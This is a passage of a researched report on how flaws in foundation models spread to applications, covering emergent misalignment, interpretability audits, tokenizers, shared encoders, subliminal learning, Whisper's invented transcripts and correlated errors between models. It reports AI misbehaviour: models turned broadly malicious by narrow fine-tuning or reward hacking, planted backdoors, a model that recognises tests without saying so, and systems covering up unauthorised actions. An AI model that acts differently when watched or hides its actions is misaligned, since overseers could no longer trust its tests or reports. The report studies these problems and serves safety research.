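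According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarises the experiment, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It did not appear when the researchers trained the models on secure code, so fine-tuning on code does not cause it by itself. It also did not appear when they trained the models on insecure code presented as educational, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as its security holes.

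*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a common method of measuring the effect, in which a second model scores answers to eight open-ended questions. An answer counts only if it is misaligned, makes sense and falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, a reckless answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" doesn't count if the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, because it was trained to give such answers.

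Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, reckless recommendations about extreme sports and even unpopular tastes in art and music. Reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning earns the reward without doing the task, has also led to it. This case is more worrying for developers because nobody has to put bad examples into the training data. The effect also appears when fine-tuning alters a network only slightly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports replications using methods that range from retraining all of a model's weights to making the smallest adjustment allowed by a common method that needs less computation.

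The results vary a good deal between models. In two widely used families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, insecure code produced the effect only in versions specialised for programming. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also finds that models broadly agree on which training examples are harmful, but the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes. A dataset that did no damage to one model may therefore still damage another.

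Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one they already know. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned from some examples to similar inputs. If so, damage should be greatest on questions that the model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data.

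To test this, they selected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) for each prompt and for the training examples, and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training example. Then they fine-tuned the models on bad data and had another model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data got answers rated more evil. The average correlation between distance and rating was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning.

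That correlation probably makes the method look better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they report the result from the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest. The model that rated the answers also agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.60 on 200 answers). But the pattern appeared in every combination and across many layers, and other evidence supports the explanation. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training examples but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. There was no link with distance in models that were simply told to play an evil character, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning merely switches on such a character.

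If Li and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment is more predictable than its discovery suggested, which weakens the Stanford argument a little. A developer can estimate before fine-tuning which questions would be most affected and test those first. But this helps only if somebody already suspects the dataset. A software company that fine-tunes a model on its own code, without knowing that much of the code is insecure, would most likely test whether the model has become better at programming and would have no particular reason to check whether it now gives dangerous medical advice.

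The experiments show that a test limited to the subject of the fine-tuning can miss a large change in the model. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning usually does such damage. In most of the experiments, researchers chose bad data deliberately, and the models trained on harmless data stayed as they were.

### What looking inside a model adds

All these tests examine only what a model does in the cases that somebody tries. In principle, inspecting the network itself could reveal a flaw before any input triggered it, much as an engineer can find a crack in a beam before the bridge falls. In ordinary software, programmers can look up the lines of code that produce a given behaviour. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that generative AI is opaque in a way that differs fundamentally from such software. Interpretability research, which tries to make generative AI less opaque,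 advanced considerably in 2026.

Much of the recent progress concerns neurons, the units of a network that each compute one number and pass it on. Individual neurons had seemed hopeless to study because many responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, and trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts again. By 2026 several groups doubted that these additional networks were necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining what a language model does takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went further and argued that researchers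 can now understand most neurons, even in very large models.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this idea on one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the others. Short descriptions in ordinary language could distinguish text that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. In one of their examples, a neuron fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the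 author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases.

These results count against the first premise of the Stanford argument, that emergent behaviour is hard to inspect, because they show that the parts of a network are easier to understand than most researchers believed. The number of parts is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although the increase was much smaller in some other families. Someone could accurately describe each of those 286,000 neurons and still not know what the model will do when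 they act together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished models.

Audits in which researchers secretly train a bad behaviour into a model and others try to discover it give more direct evidence about finding flaws. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. A successful reconstruction means the description must have kept much of the information. AI agents that used these descriptions did better than other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes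 succeeded without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

The same method also exposed a weakness in ordinary testing. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. A model that behaves better when it represents a situation as a test can pass any number of tests, and the 3/*n* bound then applies only to situations it represents that way.

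However, reading activations can still miss rare failures. A network has activations only while it processes an input, so a flaw triggered by one unusual phrase may leave no trace in them until somebody enters that phrase. Weights can be examined without running the model. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions and used the differences to find hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment and planted backdoors. This method helps a company that fine-tunes a model and has the version it started from, but it is less useful for a flaw that arose in pre-training, because there is no sound earlier version to compare.

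Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide knowledge about cyberattacks rather than delete it, although the models score lower on tests of that knowledge. A developer who looked only at the scores would believe the danger had gone. However, the neurons Shone and Dunlap studied were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers need examples of the harm, so they are best suited to flaws that somebody has already recognised.

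A detector for one kind of misbehaviour may also fail on another. Earlier research had suggested that emergently misaligned models share a pattern in their activations, which a single detector could have looked for in every model. Li and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on bad financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Between the medical model and one trained on insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, or almost none. When they removed the insecure-code pattern from the medical model, its answers became more misaligned.

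Inspection has therefore begun to find planted flaws, but not yet reliably. Such findings are the kind of evidence that would most weaken the first premise, though planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones in one respect, because the auditors know there is something to find. Two of the leading research teams have stopped aiming to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team changed its aim in 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The reasons include AI systems' attempts to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow, and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests also suggest that monitors can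 learn less than before from what models visibly do and write (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In emergent misalignment, narrow training spreads widely, but Li and colleagues found that the damage weakens with distance from the training data. The benefits of good training may weaken in the same way. If so, when a developer trains a flaw away and checks the repair with similar prompts, the flaw will seem to be gone, but the model may still have it in situations unlike those in the training or the check.

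## How a flaw passes from a shared model into applications

A flaw that a developer misses in a model can pass into products other companies build on it, depending on what those products share with the original and what the companies change. Two applications can share training data, a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces), an encoder (which turns words or images into numbers), weights, or a complete model that one company runs for everybody. Ordinary adaptation can change some of these a lot and others hardly at all, so the third premise of the Stanford argument, that applications inherit the flaws of their foundation model, holds much better in some cases than in others.

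### Training data

The ratio H, which compares the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if errors were independent, can reveal overlaps that accuracy hides. Suppose that a bank and a landlord screen the same 1,000 people with separate models, and that each wrongly rejects 100 of them. If the errors are independent, about 10 people will be on both lists. If 40 people are on both lists, then

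H = 0.04 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 4.

Each model is 90 per cent accurate either way, so an auditor who examined only one of them would not notice the difference. H also doesn't show how many people are affected, so that number has to be reported with it. In this example H cannot exceed 10, because at most 100 people can be on both lists. If each model wrongly rejected only 10 people, the same 10 in both cases, H would be 100 although far fewer people would be harmed.

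Bommasani and colleagues used this ratio in 2022 to test whether sharing data makes failures coincide. They trained two models on 1,000 German credit records, one to predict whether a loan was good and the other whether the amount exceeded 2,000. They trained three more on US census records to predict employment, health insurance and income relative to the poverty line. For each set, they compared training all the models on the same people's records with training each model on different people from the same population. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although error rates were almost identical with and without sharing. There were exceptions, partly because the number of people failed by every model is small and varies by chance.

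In the census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups but clearly higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the overlap. The difference between the two conditions also shrank as the datasets grew, because a model learns much the same thing from any two large random samples of one population. Training a foundation model on a different set of similar web pages may therefore do little to change its flaws.

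Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 hiring study shows similar sharing in real use. The vendor's classifiers all used applicants' results from the same 12 games, and the vendor took its examples of people who were not suitable employees from one database. If someone applied for another job within 330 days, the vendor reused their earlier results, so one bad session could count against them at several employers. Even so, the classifiers differed considerably. When the researchers ran every applicant through every classifier, each applicant got at least one positive recommendation. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the rate of rejection from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

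A company that adapts a foundation model can add data, but it can't easily remove what the model learned in pre-training. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can change a model's style and format, but that new facts take longer to learn and the model makes up more information as it learns them.

### Tokenizers

Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. Each token has its own entry in the network's first layer, so a company that wanted different tokens would have to retrain that layer. Nearly every application of the model therefore inherits the original developer's decisions about how to split a language into tokens.

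Many providers charge by the token, so these decisions affect what users pay, as well as how much text fits into a prompt. Câmara counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The translations have the same meaning, so they are useful for comparing prices. The table gives the number of tokens in each translation per token in the English version.

| Language | OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer | OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer | Qwen 2.5 |
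|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.67 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 | 5.32 |
| Vietnamese | 4.45 | 3.56 | 1.47 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 3.83 |

An Ethiopian company that builds on a model with OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer needs almost seven times as many tokens for this text in Amharic as in English, and no prompt or ordinary fine-tuning will change that. With Qwen 2.5, it would need fewer than four times as many. Câmara declares a conflict of interest, having founded a company that develops language models, but the tokenizers are public and anyone can repeat the count. The Ethiopian company can do so before it chooses a model. Applications therefore inherit a tokenizer's inefficiency almost completely, and there is very little uncertainty about it.

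### Frozen encoders

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often take an encoder from someone else, freeze its weights and train only the parts that use its output. If the encoder gives two different sentences exactly the same embedding, those later parts cannot distinguish them. If the embeddings are only very similar, the later parts could in principle learn to use the small difference.

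In 2023 most of the leading image generators relied on the text encoder from CLIP. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used this shared encoder to search for flaws without generating images. Their program, MultiMon, compared every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as captions for photographs. Among the pairs that a second encoder, trained only on text, gave clearly different embeddings, it kept the 150 with the most similar CLIP embeddings. One such pair was "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then read the pairs, described the general patterns in them and wrote new pairs to fit each pattern.

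MultiMon found 14 patterns of failure in CLIP, which often gave nearly the same embedding to sentences that differed in a negation, a number, a position or who was doing what. For 12 of the 14 patterns, at least half of the new sentence pairs also had nearly identical embeddings. When the researchers asked language models to guess the patterns without the examples, they named only two. The method therefore found flaws that nobody had thought to test for, but it can find only flaws that give different inputs similar embeddings.

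Two of the researchers then checked whether the failures reached finished products. They judged images from three versions of Stable Diffusion and from Midjourney 5.1, without knowing how each pair of sentences had been produced. At least one of the two images was wrong for 80 per cent of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20 per cent of the pairs GPT-4 had written when given randomly chosen captions. Some of the failures also appeared in video and 3D scene generators. One video generator, given the prompt "a wind turbine at rest", produced a turbine that was turning.

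In less than ten minutes, the researchers wrote many prompts that passed Midjourney's safety filter because they were harmless if read correctly. The generator misread the negations and references to time in them and produced gory images.

Sharing CLIP explains only part of these results. The researchers took 27 inputs that had made CLIP-based systems fail and tried them on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, which use other text encoders. About 70 per cent failed there too, so systems can apparently share errors without sharing a text encoder. Some flaws were specific to one encoder. When the researchers repeated the search on T5, DeepFloyd's encoder, they found eight patterns, two of which affected T5 but not CLIP, including confusion about what a pronoun refers to.

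Repairing CLIP alone would not have fixed these products. Their other parts had been trained to work with the old embeddings, so most of the generators would have needed retraining, as Tong and colleagues point out.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) extends the method to models that answer questions about pictures, many of which used CLIP's image encoder. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs that CLIP embedded almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, embedded very differently. They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog was facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly. Models got credit only when they answered both questions about a pair correctly, and most scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

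The questions covered nine kinds of visual detail. Two open models that used CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This doesn't establish that CLIP was the cause, because nine categories are few and some details may be hard for any model. Changing the encoder gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced part of CLIP's output with DINOv2's, the model saw such details better, although too large a share of DINOv2 made it worse at following instructions. Using a larger version of CLIP helped with only two of the nine kinds. The scores come from 2023 models and are little guide to how well current models see, but a developer who freezes an encoder today still depends on which visual details it keeps.

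### Weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so it could in principle remove any flaw the weights contain. In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues expected failures to coincide more when adaptation left more of the foundation model unchanged. They adapted RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to four tasks that included classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Training only a small layer on top gave the highest H, their measure of how much failures coincide, as expected. But BitFit, a method that leaves 99.92 per cent of the weights unchanged, gave about the same H as full fine-tuning. The proportion of weights that two applications share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

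The image results were further from what the researchers had expected. They built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were adapted from CLIP, and others were trained from random weights on these photographs alone. The models trained from random weights had the highest H. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so. If that is right, building on a shared model can make failures less alike when the alternative is training only on a small shared dataset.

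Research on social bias tests inheritance more directly, because researchers can change a model's bias before adapting it and see whether the application's bias changes too. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they either reduced the model's bias with a standard method, added random noise to some of its weights, or replaced it with a network that had no pre-training. These changes made little difference to bias after fine-tuning. Even with the bias-reduction method, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

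In the unaltered model, bias towards an occupation before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it (0.43), but Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. The pre-training text and the biographies used in fine-tuning reflect the same stereotypes about who becomes a nurse or a surgeon. The application would therefore have learned much of the bias from its own data, even without inheriting it from the shared model. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also attributes most of the bias after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning data.

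Pre-training mattered more when Steed and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They deleted all comments that mentioned particular groups from the data on toxic comments, which removed the usual pattern of bias from a network without pre-training, but not from RoBERTa. The fine-tuned RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because it had learned the word's use as an insult from the web. A bias that a company introduces through its own data can thus be harder to remove because of the foundation model underneath.

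Prompting doesn't change any of the model's weights, so there is more reason to expect an application to inherit the model's flaws. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models read sentences that mentioned two occupations and had to say which one a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this with and without a prompt that set out the task. The biases measured with the prompt and without it had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate test on other characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

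A high correlation means that the same occupations stayed biased in the same directions, but the amount of bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average difference between "he" and "she" from 22 percentage points to about 10. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people. They compared each model with itself and, unlike Steed and colleagues, did not alter its original bias, so they make no claim about causes. The two studies suggest that a company that only writes prompts should expect to keep most of the model's pattern of bias, while one that fine-tunes should look first at its own data.

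Bias is also an unusual flaw, because the same stereotypes are common in almost any large collection of text. A flaw absent from the fine-tuning data might behave differently. For example, Câmara notes that flaws deliberately planted in a model can survive later safety training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, a practice called distillation. They can filter out text that shows an obvious flaw, but this may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output seemed unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

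Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
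4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the cat more often than before.

The original experiments also covered misaligned behaviour, and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers. According to Scientific American, the effect appeared only when teacher and student had very similar networks, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filtering had missed some references to the trait. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but said they had found the effect without such references.

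One proposed explanation is that a network cannot change the probability of one token without also changing the probabilities of others. In a particular network, making "cat" more likely might also make the number 782 slightly more likely. A student model with the same starting weights has the same connection, so learning to write 782 more often also makes it more likely to write "cat". In a different base model, 782 might be connected to a different token or to none in particular.

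Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but easy to disrupt. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the original work and supported its claims. But the effect varied between traits and tasks, and was almost absent in one model.

Nief and colleagues traced much of this variation to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by keeping the original weights and learning a small correction to add to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4 per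 cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains the strong results that Cloud and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Traits can also sometimes pass between a teacher and a student that don't share a base model, although a shared base first seemed necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass from a teacher based on OLMo to a student based on Qwen. However, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes traits that did pass between model families. The researchers told a Qwen model that it was a different AI system, removed every mention of that system's name from its output,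 and trained a Gemma model on the result. For each of the five identities they tried, the Gemma model ranked the false identity first when tested. Preferences for animals and plants passed between the families more weakly. Training on output from a different base model probably reduces the risk, but a developer can't rely on it to keep a flaw out.

### Hosted models and the Whisper transcripts

Developers who use a model that another company hosts can change only the instructions, the checks on the answers and the software around it. A flaw in the hosted model can reach all its customers, but so can a repair, as when OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update. Hosts also add filters and other safeguards to their models. Câmara points out that the same model can therefore behave differently on another service, and that a company should repeat its tests when it changes provider.

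When developers publish a model's weights, they can't repair the copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Whisper sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke, including racial comments and imaginary medical treatments. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described the problem to them.

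The flaw mattered to hospitals because the company Nabla had built a medical transcription product on Whisper. Nabla did this despite OpenAI's warning about where people should use the model, according to Landymore in *AI Model Used By Hospitals Caught Making Up Details About Patients*. Slator's *OpenAI’s Transcription Tool Whisper Faces Bad Press for Healthcare Hallucinations* reports that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a tool based on Whisper, and that Nabla's product had covered about seven million medical visits.

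Estimates of how often Whisper invents text differ widely. Entrepreneur mentions one study that found inventions in 312 of 13,140 audio clips, or 2.4 per cent, and a researcher at the University of Michigan who found them in 80 per cent of transcripts. Part of the difference may come from the length of the recordings. If each clip has an independent 2.4 per cent chance of containing an invention, a recording as long as 60 clips has about a 76 per cent chance of containing at least one. Sound quality and the way people speak probably matter too. Allison Koenecke, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2024), judged nearly 40 per cent of the inventions harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker.

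These figures are for Whisper itself, and the rate in Nabla's product could be higher or lower. Nabla can reduce the harm without changing the model, for instance by keeping the recording so that a doctor can check the transcript against it. But a transcript with an invented sentence can read well, so the doctor may see no reason to check. OpenAI has released newer transcription models since 2024, but a company that runs its own copy of Whisper doesn't benefit from them until it replaces that copy.

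### Choices that people leave to the model

A model's habits can also pass into work that people do with its help. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem. Burtch examined 61,565 programs that contestants published for 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

Many of these programs set a random seed so that running them again gives the same result. Almost any number works, but programmers have long favoured 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42 per cent of programs with a seed used this number. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent did.

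To see whether programs were becoming more alike in other ways, Burtch removed the seeds and comments and compared the rest of the code by two methods. One measured whether programs used the same words and symbols. The other used an AI model trained to recognise code that does similar things, even when written differently. After 2022, contestants' code became more alike in wording, but how they approached the problems showed no clear change. The wording converged most in variable names and in routine code for loading data and drawing graphs. Contestants' use of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

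Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing the algorithm themselves but leaving routine details to an AI assistant, which tends to make the same choices for everyone. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because 42 was already becoming more popular and contestants also learn from each other's code. But programs whose comments looked more like AI writing were more likely to use 42, even after Burtch accounted for differences between contestants and competitions. Programs were also worded more similarly in competitions with more AI-written code. Their approaches were slightly more alike by one measure, so the similarity wasn't entirely limited to routine details.

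The seed 42 is harmless in most programs, but an insecure default setting could spread in the same way. People's methods may converge more elsewhere than on Kaggle, where contestants win by finding something better than their rivals. A programmer at work who asks an assistant to fix a bug may not care how it does so, in which case the model determines the method as well as the variable names.

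## Whether different models fail on the same cases

A company worried about inheriting a flaw from one model can build on two models from different suppliers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because about 70 per cent of the failure-causing inputs that Tong and colleagues carried over from CLIP-based image generators also caused failures in generators with other text encoders. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs safer by having several people independently write versions of the same program.

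### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several programmers write their own versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method depends on the versions failing independently, so that two of them rarely fail on the same input.

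Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with a reference program's. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests.

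Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. The students were told not to discuss the work, and in the researchers' first analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot the 180-degree case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 if they lie on opposite sides.

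About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in two or more versions. They suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, and that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. AI models could become more alike in the same way if their developers all use the same public tests to look for flaws.

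The experiment covered one problem and programs of about a thousand lines at most. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. The idea is now attracting interest again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many programs written from one specification because language models have made programs so cheap to write.

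Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let *d* be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is *d*². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

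P(both fail) = mean of *d*² = (mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict, and the variance is the excess over that rate. Suppose that nine inputs in ten never cause a failure, while each of the rest makes half of all programs fail. The average program then fails on 5 per cent of inputs, so two programs that failed independently would both fail on 0.25 per cent. But two programs picked at random would both fail on 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. The excess is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

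Two AI models could therefore share no data, code or staff and still fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Difficulty in this formula also depends on who writes the programs. Programmers who had learned geometry differently might have found the straight-line check easy and something else hard.

### Commercial systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for joint failures in commercial AI systems. They used a 2020–2022 audit of systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. The audit covered recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. It tested three systems on each task, using 11 test datasets in all. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often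 than independent errors would predict. The table compares three of the datasets. Its figures for independent errors come from multiplying the three systems' error rates.

| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
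| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On many of the sets, the other two systems also failed on roughly half of the inputs that the best system got wrong. A customer who switched suppliers after a failure would often have found that the new system failed on the same input.

Improvements to individual systems did little for the inputs that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system improved by 2.5 percentage points on WAIMAI. Among the texts that both rivals got wrong, it corrected its answers on 78 but began to fail on 78 others, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong stayed the same. Across all the improvements in the audit, about 10 per cent of the gains came on inputs that both other systems failed, although such inputs made up 27 per cent of those with room for improvement.

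Human experts also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the doctors' outcomes coincided more than the models' did. But among patients with the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while among those with the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The doctors showed no significant difference between skin tones in this respect.

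The study could not establish why the commercial systems failed together, because their makers disclosed little about data or design. Some of the systems may have shared a component, or the same inputs may have been hard for all of them.

### Language models

Much more data exists on language models, because public leaderboards keep each model's answer to every question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs by hand for comparison.

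One study compared every pair of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, each question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict.

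On HELM, a Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A customer who bought from both companies to guard against errors would have gained almost no protection.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much different characteristics add to a pair's agreement on wrong answers.

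| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Added if the same company made both | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if they have the same base architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same maker in determining how alike models' errors were. This is a problem for buyers, who want the most accurate models and would have to choose from those whose errors are most alike.

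Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure starts from the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions agree on 82 per cent of them (81 per cent when both are right and 1 per cent when both are wrong). The measure is the extra agreement as a share of the most that is possible:

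(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

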